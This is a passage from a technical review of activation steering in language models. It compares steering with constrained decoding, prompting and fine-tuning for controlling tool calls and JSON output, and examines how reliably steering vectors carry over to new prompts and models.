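| Qwen3-4B, steering on shuffled prompts | 24.3% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, random vector on flagged prompts | 5.6% | 80.0% |

Knowing when to intervene clearly matters, because the same vectors helped little on shuffled prompts. The choice of vector mattered much less for unnecessary calls on Qwen3-4B, where even a random vector removed most of them, perhaps because any disturbance at the right moment can stop a call. The real vectors did more to recover required calls. About half of the average gain on required calls comes from Gemma 3 4B, which rose from 7.8% to 50.8%.

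For comparison, steering Qwen3-14B on every prompt reduced its unnecessary calls but also cut its correct required calls from 76.7% to 58.1%.

### Filling in the arguments

Wrong arguments are common, and there is little evidence that steering can correct them. In Ke and colleagues' data, 10% to 49% of Qwen3-4B's calls had wrong argument values, depending on the source of the requests. A detector that read the finished call could recognise many such errors, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 across the six models. Steering did not change the error rate in either direction, and Ke and colleagues did not test blocking or rewriting the flagged calls. Their score for required calls checks that the necessary fields are present, but not that the values are right.

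Wu and colleagues checked whether arguments fit the schema after steering had changed the tool. They used 30 pairs of tools, and compared steering with simply writing the new tool's name into the answer:

| Model | Original tool, no steering | New tool, name written in | New tool, steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 60% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 53% | 43% |

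The two methods gave similar results, and Llama's gap disappears on the 23 pairs where steering changed the name. The arguments therefore seem to follow from the name, with no additional effect from the vector. Familiar field names also matter. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with labels such as `p1` and `p2`, only 0% to 30% of calls fitted the schema.

A steered tool call can have arguments that fit the schema but are useless. When Gemma's answer to "Set alarm for 7am" was steered towards the stock-price tool, the model filled in the ticker symbol for Apple. When it was steered towards the directions tool, the model requested a route to the nearest hospital. No arguments would have been right, because neither tool can set an alarm.

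Wu and colleagues also tried to steer an argument's value directly, but failed. A more realistic test of steering the tool's name would take requests where the model picks the wrong tool, steer the model to the right one, and compare every argument with a reference answer.

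## How far does an intervention carry over to new prompts and models?

Most of the success rates so far are averages over prompts that resemble the ones used to build the vector. Anyone who wants to rely on a vector also needs to know how much its effect varies between prompts, how often it has the opposite of the intended effect, and whether it still works when the wording, system message or model changes.

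Suppose two vectors are both meant to make a model answer in JSON. For each prompt, the margin is the logit of `{` minus the logit of the likeliest prose opening, and the vector's effect is the change in that margin. Here are invented effects on ten prompts:

| | Prompts 1–4 | Prompts 5–10 | Average | Standard deviation | Pushed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even vector | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0% |
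| Uneven vector | +4 | −1 | +1 | 2.4 | 60% |

The averages are equal, but the second vector pushes six of the ten prompts away from JSON. A success rate measured at one strength can hide this too. If every prompt starts with a margin of −1.5, the second vector produces JSON on four prompts and the first on none, so the second looks better. If the effects grow in proportion to strength, doubling the strength makes the first vector produce JSON on all ten prompts, while the second still produces it on four.

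### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this problem in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about traits such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The model answers with a single token, "A" or "B" in some sets and "Yes" or "No" in others. For each set, they computed a difference in means between activations at the answer that shows the trait, $y^+$, and at the one that does not, $y^-$. They then added the vector at the last token of new questions and measured

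$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope of the line that best fits these values is the steerability. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect, and the researchers call such inputs anti-steerable.

The slopes varied widely within every set. In several sets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, even though the vector came from questions of the same kind. Steering can also break outputs that were correct without it. Tahimic and Cheng's vector broke 14.66% of the programs that the unsteered model had written correctly.

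Some of the variation had a trivial source, which was the letter assigned to the wanted answer. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the trait, so the vector should not have favoured either one. Yet on one set the model was easier to steer when the wanted answer was B, and on another when it was A. A JSON vector could have a similar weakness. For instance, it might work better on requests that already contain a list or some code, and a researcher would only notice by comparing results across kinds of request.

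### New wording and new models

Tan and colleagues also added text to the user or system message that encouraged or discouraged the trait, then applied vectors built with one wording to prompts with another. Steerability fell somewhat on average, more for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat than for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Traits that were easy to steer with the original wording mostly remained so, with a rank correlation between the two settings of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen.

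Vectors tended to transfer less well when the model's unsteered behaviour differed between the two settings, although this correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This is inconvenient because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it does not already do, such as producing JSON when it ignores a system message asking for it.

Traits that were more steerable in one model also tended to be more steerable in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The researchers built separate vectors for each model, so this result does not show that a vector carries over from one model to another. Models of different sizes usually have residual streams of different widths, so one model's vector cannot be added to another's residual stream without some translation. Stolfo and colleagues could move vectors from instruction-tuned to base Gemma models because these pairs share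 an architecture and most of their training.

For JSON, there is less evidence of agreement between models. Stolfo and colleagues found a layer that was usable without a written instruction in only one of four models. Component scaling does not carry over directly either, since Rai and colleagues had to select heads and a scaling factor separately for each model.

### Can geometry predict reliability?

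Tan and colleagues showed that steering works badly for some traits but could only partly explain why. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), looked for an explanation in the activations used to build the vectors. It covered 36 of the same question sets on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues had reported the main findings earlier in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025).

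The first predictor is directional agreement. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ is the difference between the two activations in pair $i$, and $\mathbf{v}$ is the average of these differences, then the agreement is the mean over all pairs of

$$\cos(\boldsymbol{\delta}_i, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}.$$

When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, so their average is much shorter than a typical difference. Individual differences were about twice as long as their average in the most steerable sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Because the differences within a set have similar lengths, these ratios imply that the mean cosine between a difference and the average is about 0.5 in the best sets and below 0.25 in the worst. Even a vector that steers well is therefore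 only a rough match for most of the pairs used to compute it.

The second predictor is separability. Braun projected the activations onto the line through the two group means and calculated

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the means of the two groups along the line, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. If the means are at 1 and −1, standard deviations of 0.5 give $d' = 4$, with almost no overlap, while standard deviations of 2 give $d' = 1$, with a great deal.

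Across the 36 sets, both measures correlated significantly with a larger average effect and a smaller share of inputs pushed the wrong way. They rank behaviours but do not identify the individual prompts on which steering will fail. The evidence is also correlational, and Braun suggests that agreement, separability and good steering may all result from the model having one consistent direction for the behaviour.

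A simulation in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) fits this suggestion. It used artificial data with a known true direction, and measures of this kind strongly tracked how closely the recovered direction matched the true one.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable where no single direction approximates the behaviour, and that such behaviours need a more flexible intervention than a constant vector. Part of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In a hard-to-steer set, two groups of activations overlapped along the line between their means but separated fully along a direction found by a trained classifier. However, Braun fitted each classifier to 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions each and plotted those same activations. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups, even if the labels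 are random. The separation therefore does not show that the model has a usable direction that the difference in means missed.

Changing the kind of training prompt did not stop steering vectors from pushing some inputs the wrong way. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, with and without explicit instructions, worked examples and a pre-written answer. Vectors for the same trait often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but none was clearly better than the others. Depending on the kind of prompt, they pushed 29% to 43% of test inputs the wrong way.

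This comparison also shows that directional agreement is a limited predictor of steering. When the prompts contained instructions and no pre-written answer, the differences pointed in such similar directions that ten pairs were usually enough to get close to the final vector. Yet these vectors steered no more reliably than the rest. This may be partly because Braun tested all the vectors on one question format, which could favour those built from that format. But adding the same instruction to every prompt will tend to produce similar differences, whether or not they are useful for steering.

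Format vectors usually come from prompts that repeat the same instruction, so the tight cluster that Stolfo and colleagues saw for JSON may reflect that repetition. It is not good evidence that the vector will work on most requests. Directional agreement would be more informative for comparing formats whose vectors all come from the same kind of prompt, but this also needs testing.

### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

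Geometry predicts which behaviours are steerable before anyone steers the model. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, instead begin steering and predict from the first few tokens whether a particular attempt will succeed. They steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 targets on 50 prompts, at up to 45 strengths, which produced 1.4 million answers. GPT-5-nano sorted the answers into three groups:

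- too weak, where the answer makes sense but lacks the target
- successful, where it makes sense and shows the target
- too strong, where it no longer answers the prompt sensibly

To make a prediction, the researchers let the steered model write up to six tokens, then run the unsteered model over the same text and compare the two sets of activations at several layers. Because the text is identical, any difference comes directly from the steering. One of the most useful signals is how closely this difference still points along the steering vector after passing through later layers. A classifier made of many small decision trees combines the signals.

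Its accuracy is a macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for the three outcomes so that the commonest one does not dominate. The table shows the range over the three models for difference-in-means vectors, alongside a version that knew only the strength and the vector's length:

| Information available to the classifier | Known targets, new prompts | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and vector length only | 0.68–0.78 | 0.52–0.64 |
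| Activations as well | 0.80–0.81 | 0.69–0.72 |

For known targets, much of the classifier's accuracy comes from knowing the strength of the steering vector, and on the Llama model the activations added almost nothing. The activations helped more on new targets. The classifier recognised at least 87% of the steering attempts that were too strong, but it mistook 20% to 37% of the successful attempts for ones that were too weak.

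The predictor is most useful for choosing a strength for each prompt. The researchers ranked all the strengths by predicted success, generated full answers for up to 20 of them, and stopped at the first success. This found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every strength, with about 11% of the generated tokens. A search that started with the weakest strength and stopped at the first success needed about two and a half times as many tokens as the search guided by the predictor.

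These savings exclude the time spent generating training data, which was about a day and a half on 15 GPUs for each combination of model and steering method. The search also needs something to check every full answer. For JSON, a parser could do this with almost no computation, whereas Fan and colleagues needed another language model.

The first two tokens accounted for more than 75% of the predictor's information by one measure of importance. Relying on early tokens suits predicting format choice but is less promising for predicting syntactic validity, since the first six tokens are unlikely to show whether the model will omit a bracket 300 tokens later.

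### How formats compared with other targets

Fan and colleagues come closest to measuring how a format vector's effect varies between prompts. Their 50 "low-level" targets include a JSON object, a YAML block, a markdown table and text in capitals. The "mid-level" targets concern matters such as tone and hedging, and the "high-level" ones concern personas, topics and overall framing. With difference-in-means vectors, the success rates were:

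| Model | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |

The researchers infer that steering vectors capture surface features of text less well than more abstract ones. That conclusion is premature for formats. The rates appear to pool all strengths, including many that were too weak or too strong, so they are much lower than a well-chosen strength would give. The low-level group also mixes JSON with rhyming couplets and "exactly 3 bullet points", so its average does not show how JSON did. Letter case is also in this group, although Xie found it easy to steer, as did Stolfo and colleagues. Finally, Fan and colleagues took their vectors from finished examples, a source that worked poorly in Ye and colleagues' comparison.

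More encouragingly for formats, they found that the range of strengths that worked differed greatly between targets but less between prompts. If this holds for JSON, one strength might work for most requests, though it would have to be found separately for each format. Xie's high success rate for JSON also suggests this, but the check was lenient.

Validity is a harder test of reliability than format choice because one answer contains many chances to fail. Tan et al. and Braun measured a single choice between two tokens, which is a fair model of choosing between JSON and prose. But if a vector caused an error at 1% of the brackets and quotation marks in an object, independently each time, an object with 50 of them would be intact only about 60% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$). An error rate that would be tolerable for format choice could therefore make many objects invalid, and studies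 of one-token answers cannot detect this.

### Does steering recreate the model's own activations?

Whether a vector carries over might also depend on how it works. If it puts the model into the state that a written instruction would have produced, later layers should respond as they normally do. There is less reason to expect a vector to work in new contexts if it produces the same answer in another way.

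Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They began with an edit that clearly changes the model's state. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle with eight states, in which the model writes down the new state after every move. Then they changed the activation at one written state so that it encoded a different state, without changing the visible text. In the two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for control edits. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match.

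In the first version of the puzzle, a steering vector produced the wanted next state 64% of the time. Only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the part of the activation that the successful edit had used, although the two seemed to do much the same thing judging by the output.

Open brackets are also a state that changes by fixed rules, so the same method could test interventions on syntax. If an edit makes the model treat an open object as a list, the model should close the list with `]` after any number of items, and then close whatever was open outside it. Gao and colleagues' edit to the type of quotation mark tested only the first step.

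Shih and colleagues then turned to ordinary tasks, with one Qwen and one Llama model. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations. In a shuffled version, the same words appeared with the wrong translations. The researchers tried to restore the right behaviour on shuffled prompts, using a vector that averages the outputs of selected attention heads on correct prompts. They compared it with activations from the matching correct prompt. A score of 1 equals the improvement from replacing the last token's activation at the chosen layer and every later one:

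| Change to the shuffled prompt's activations | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Other directions, same length as the vector | 0.18 to 0.67 | −0.32 to 0.09 |

"Natural size" is the distance between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. The vectors that worked were 77 times this size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Neither the model's own activation nor a vector of natural size had much effect, so the successful vectors did not work simply by recreating the normal activation at that layer. In Qwen, three other directions, including a vector for another task, did better than the intended vector (0.61 to 0.67). In Llama, only the intended vector helped much.

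In a further test, the researchers changed which labels stood for the answers without changing the task. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed tied to the old ones. Such a vector would be a poor choice for structured output, because a developer may rename a field or a permitted value at any time.

The results cover one task and one early layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there. At that layer, the correct and shuffled prompts produced nearly the same activation at the last token, so copying it would change little. This is perhaps because the attention heads that collect information from the examples come later. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant state may lie at other tokens or form in later layers.

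Gong and colleagues found the opposite in their experiment on tool calls. Replacing the activation at a single layer was enough to trigger the calls, and adding the average difference, which is by definition about natural in size, worked just as well. Changing a decision about format therefore does not always require a very large push. But matching the model's own activations does not guarantee transfer, since the same vector was much less effective on long multi-turn prompts.

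## When is steering preferable to prompting, fine-tuning or constrained decoding?

A steering vector that works well on average can still fail on individual prompts, which is a serious weakness when a program has to read every answer. Constrained decoding is the usual way to rule out invalid output, and it doesn't need access to activations. The case for steering therefore depends on what constrained decoding doesn't do.

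### How constrained decoding works

A parser runs alongside the model, and the decoder repeats four steps for every token:

1. The parser updates its state from the text so far, for example which brackets are open and which field comes next.
2. From that state, it works out which tokens could come next in a text that still has a valid ending.
3. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the mask.
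4. The decoder renormalises, dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.

For simple patterns such as dates, the parser can be a finite-state automaton, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. Nested formats need a pushdown automaton, which also keeps a stack of open brackets, as Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) explain in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*.

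Suppose a model has written `{"attendees": ["Leo", "Mia"` and assigns these probabilities to the next token (leaving spaces aside):

| Next token | Model | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| `}` | 0.45 | 0 |
| `]` | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| `,` | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0 |

The likeliest token was the wrong bracket, and the mask removes it. The model still chooses between ending the list and adding a guest.

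Tokens do not always match the units of a grammar. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a round and a curly bracket form a single token, but the parser assigns them to different segments. Their decoder keeps only the part of such a token that fits the current segment, then requires the next token to begin with that part and continue validly.

### What the guarantee covers

Constrained decoding keeps the text at every step the beginning of some valid output, so the whole output is valid if generation finishes. But a model can keep adding items to a list until it reaches the length limit, and Panahi attributed many of his constrained model's broken outputs to that limit. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes a stricter mask that allows a token only if a valid ending is still reachable within a set number of tokens.

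The guarantee also depends on how much of the schema the software supports. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each accepted only some of the rules a JSON schema can contain. On company filings with a 369-field schema, none of the outputs were valid, with or without these modes. Vendors also differ in how strictly they enforce a schema, according to *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026).

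A grammar cannot check whether a meeting should last 30 minutes or 180. Li and colleagues extend the guarantee to part of the content with a parser that tracks which variables exist and their types. For sLua, a simplified programming language with strict types, their decoder produces only programs that conform to those types and a given set of functions. With further restrictions on the language, the programs also end without runtime errors. They use the decoder to generate new rules for a video game, though a program it produces can still implement the wrong rule.

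Constrained decoding slows generation moderately. In *STAGE* (2026), which concerns turning documents into JSON, it raised median latency by about 9% and lowered throughput by 15%, and compiling each schema took 19 milliseconds. Li and colleagues save time by sampling a token before checking it, since modern models usually write valid code anyway.

### How the mask distorts the model's choices

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) analyse the side effects of masking in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, a paper from March 2026. Write $p(t)$ for the model's probability of token $t$, and $a$ for the total probability of the allowed tokens. After the mask, each allowed token has probability $q(t) = p(t)/a$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is then

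$$\sum_{t} q(t)\ln\frac{q(t)}{p(t)} = \ln\frac{1}{a} = -\ln a,$$

because $q(t)/p(t)$ equals $1/a$ for every allowed token.

Suppose the model gave `{` a probability of only 0.1 at the start of the answer, because prose was much more likely. The penalty for forcing the bracket is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ nats (natural-log units). The step in the table above, where $a = 0.5$, adds another 0.7, for a total of about 3.0 nats. The unconstrained model would have stayed within the grammar at both steps only 5% of the time.

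In constrained decoding, the mask does harm when it leads the model to different content. It can block the model's most likely next token without doing so. For example, if the model was about to write "Sure!" and then the right object, forcing `{` loses nothing of value.

A small example in *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) shows how constrained decoding can distort a model's output probabilities. A grammar allows 17 strings of zeros and ones, all equally likely under the model, so each should have a probability of 1/17. Only one of them, 00000, begins with 0. The mask allows both digits at the first step, and the model picks 0 half of the time. After a 0, the mask allows only more zeros, so 00000 comes out with a probability of 1/2 and the other 16 strings share the remaining half.

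In general, masking divides a valid string's original probability by the product of $a$ at each step. It therefore favours strings that pass through points where the allowed tokens had little probability. Reddy and colleagues' formula implies this bias too, although they describe the opposite, a pull towards text that is easy to keep valid.

### Drafting before constraining

Constrained decoding can greatly reduce accuracy on problems that need several steps of reasoning. Reddy and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 competition maths problems. It scored 71.4% with a plain prompt, 71.2% when the prompt also described the schema, and 43.6% when they added the mask to that second prompt. Across six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, adding the mask without changing the prompt lowered accuracy by 9 to 28 percentage points.

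Constrained decoding seems to do little harm when the answer is already in the source. *Lot Machine* (2026), which extracts records from auction catalogues, found a small gain from constrained decoding in most models. The small, locally run models it tested produced no valid JSON from a prompt alone.

Reddy and colleagues' remedy is to let the model write a free draft, then add the draft to the prompt and generate the structured answer under the mask. This needs no training, but the model has to generate text twice. An answer counts as correct only if it is also valid. The table averages their results over the six models:

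| Task | Prompt only | Prompt with examples | Mask | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 54.7% | 62.8% | 64.5% | 77.8% |
| Symbolic maths | 21.3% | 24.8% | 18.5% | 32.0% |
| Competition maths | 27.6% | 30.1% | 29.0% | 41.9% |
| Logic formulas | 0.2% | 0.2% | 19.5% | 24.3% |

The reported overall rise is from 32.9% to 43.5%, although the individual results average 44.0%. On school maths, the two smallest models gained most, rising from 15.2% to 39.0% and from 49.4% to 73.9%. On symbolic maths, drafting only tied with worked examples in the prompt for these two models. Masking without a draft did worse than worked examples for five of the six models on that task.

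According to Reddy and colleagues, the draft reduces the distortion by raising the probability of allowed tokens. Their example suggests a simpler explanation. The model has to solve $3(2x-1)=81$ and return an object with a single field for the answer. With masking but no draft, it answers 27, which is the value of $2x-1$, an intermediate step. With a draft, it correctly answers 14. The draft contains the working that the object has no room for, so drafting may help mainly by letting the model reason before it answers. Testing a draft that describes the format but leaves out the solution would help separate the two explanations.

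The method in *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does both in one pass. It lets the model reason freely until it writes a trigger token, then applies the mask.

### Training the model to fit the grammar

Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (September 2026) instead change the model with *GrammarRL*, a method that needs inputs and a grammar but no correct answers. For each input, the model generates four valid candidates under the mask. A frozen copy of the model scores each candidate on how likely it is given the input and on how well the input can be reconstructed from it. The second score penalises vague answers that would suit almost any input. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring candidates more likely.

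Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were trained on three tasks: translating English into glosses (a written notation for sign language), classifying abstracts, and listing named entities. The last two tasks used JSON output. When both were decoded by taking the most likely allowed token at each step, the trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average than those without this training, and they ran no slower.

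Beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and returns the most likely one at the end, needs no training but took about three times as much compute to run. On named entities, it beat the trained models at all three sizes, by 0.7 to 7.0 points. Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much the gains would vary between runs. The trained models also need retraining for each new grammar.

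Ordinary fine-tuning on finished examples can improve form and content together. In *STAGE*, a fine-tuned model passed the schema check 3.0 points more often than the constrained base model. The base model would have passed every time if the mask had enforced the whole schema and every output had finished, so probably either the mask missed part of the schema or some outputs were incomplete. The gain depended on the training data, as training on three other text-to-JSON datasets lowered schema validity by 6.8 to 47.9 points.

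### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Temporal logic shows how little a grammar can say about content. It extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as "always" ($\Box$) and "eventually" ($\Diamond$), and engineers use it to specify what a robot must do. English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, translate the command "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" as

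$$\Diamond(\text{red\_room} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{green\_room}).$$

Replacing the first $\Diamond$ with $\Box$ leaves the formula grammatical, but the new formula would require the robot to be in the red room at all times.

English and colleagues' system first uses a small model to replace phrases such as "the red room" with numbered placeholders. A second model, T5, then writes the formula under a mask that allows between 1 and 20 of the roughly 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary at each step. They also apply the mask during training, using the correct formula to track the parser's state. The model therefore gets no training signal about invalid tokens. It learns to choose between valid tokens but not to avoid invalid ones, so it would probably still need the mask after training.

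Trained on 2,000 examples, the system translated 99.1% to 99.9% of commands correctly on three datasets. These datasets contain few distinct formulas, only 39 in one of them, so much of the task is matching each sentence to a familiar formula. When English and colleagues trained the system on two datasets and tested it on the third, accuracy ranged from 21% to 63%. A comparison system did worse, at 15% to 60%. The output was grammatical in every case, so a parser would not have caught the errors.

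### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Constrained decoding is the better tool for keeping syntax valid. Steering competes more directly with prompting and fine-tuning, because all three can change what a model writes within a grammar. The practical differences are considerable:

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Constrained decoding | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The prompt | The weights, or a provider's training service | Next-token probabilities, or a provider's structured-output mode | The activations |
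| Data needed | None, or a few examples | Usually many examples | A grammar or schema | Tens to hundreds of contrasting prompts, or a trained SAE |
| Cost per answer | A longer prompt | None after training | A check at every token | Adding a vector, almost free |
| Guarantees valid syntax | No | No | Yes, if the output finishes | No |
| How to undo it | Delete the instruction | Remove the adapter or restore the old weights | Turn off the mask | Stop adding the vector |

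Steering takes little compute to run, is easy to reverse, and can be adjusted in strength. However, it requires access to activations, which most users of commercial models don't have.

Most direct comparisons of these methods test control over topic rather than format. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to make Llama 3.1 8B mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on mentioning the tower, on following the request and on fluency. Louapre combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one rating is low. Prompting with a written instruction scored 1.67, and steering by adding an SAE feature scored 0.44.

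At strengths below 5, the feature had almost no effect, and above about 10 the model wrote gibberish. Even at the best strength, 8.5, it worked on some prompts and failed on others. Clamping the feature and penalising repeated tokens improved the results, but the instruction still worked better. A repetition penalty would be risky for JSON, which has to repeat quotation marks, colons and field names.

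Jørgensen and Hansen claim in the title of their May 2026 paper that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but their steering only came close to LoRA fine-tuning and fell short of prompting. They took the LoRA score from an earlier study with different target concepts, and their own topics were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The claim is therefore weaker than it sounds, and they did not test any output formats. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

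The direct evidence on formats comes from Xie's work. The JSON vector worked better than a single added word, and steering sometimes worked better than a full instruction for controlling letter case. Nobody seems to have compared a JSON vector with both a full instruction and a fine-tuned model on the same requests.

Steering is therefore most suitable for a property that no grammar can express, that should stay constant through the answer, and that a written instruction does not control well. Examples are how readily a model calls a tool and, on the small Gemma models, letter case. A developer who only needs valid JSON should try a clear instruction and constrained decoding first, then fine-tuning if the values are wrong.

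### Could steering help constrained decoding?

Reddy and colleagues recommend making allowed tokens more likely before applying the grammar mask. They do this with a draft, but a steering vector for JSON might have a similar effect. Nobody appears to have published a test of a steering vector combined with a grammar mask.

The arithmetic is encouraging at first sight. If a vector raises the logits of all allowed tokens by $\delta$, their total probability changes from $a$ to

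$$a' = \frac{a\,e^{\delta}}{a\,e^{\delta} + 1 - a}.$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $\delta = 4.4$, steering raises the allowed tokens' total probability to 0.9, and the distance between the masked and unmasked distributions at that step falls from 2.3 nats to 0.1. But the masked output would be exactly the same, because renormalising cancels any push that all allowed tokens share. If only one token is allowed, the mask forces it with or without steering. The 0.1 nats is also the distance from the steered model, not from the original one.

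When a mask limits which tokens a model can output, steering can change the output only by favouring some allowed tokens over others or by changing the activations that later steps use. If a model that was about to write prose chooses worse values after the mask forces it into JSON, a steering vector might help by putting it in a more suitable state before it begins. However, a vector computed in advance cannot supply the working for a particular maths problem, which a draft can.

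The mask could in turn correct some side effects of steering. It would have blocked the stray "fastjson" in Xie's outputs and the misplaced quotation marks in Panahi's. But Panahi's vector also damaged the content, and without the syntax errors that damage would have been harder to notice, because the output would have parsed.

A more promising use is to steer the text inside the fields. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tested this with prompts for a JSON object in which one field copies a document and two others each show a different steered property, such as positive sentiment. Steering at a fixed strength sometimes altered the copied text or broke the schema. When the strength varied with the context, the same vectors produced both properties without breaking the schema. Constrained decoding could have prevented the broken schemas but not the changes to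 the copied text, because the schema allows any string in that field.

A useful experiment would generate answers to the same requests with the mask alone, then with the mask plus a JSON vector, a random vector, a written instruction or a draft. All the outputs that finished would parse, so the experiment would have to compare the values in the fields with a reference answer.
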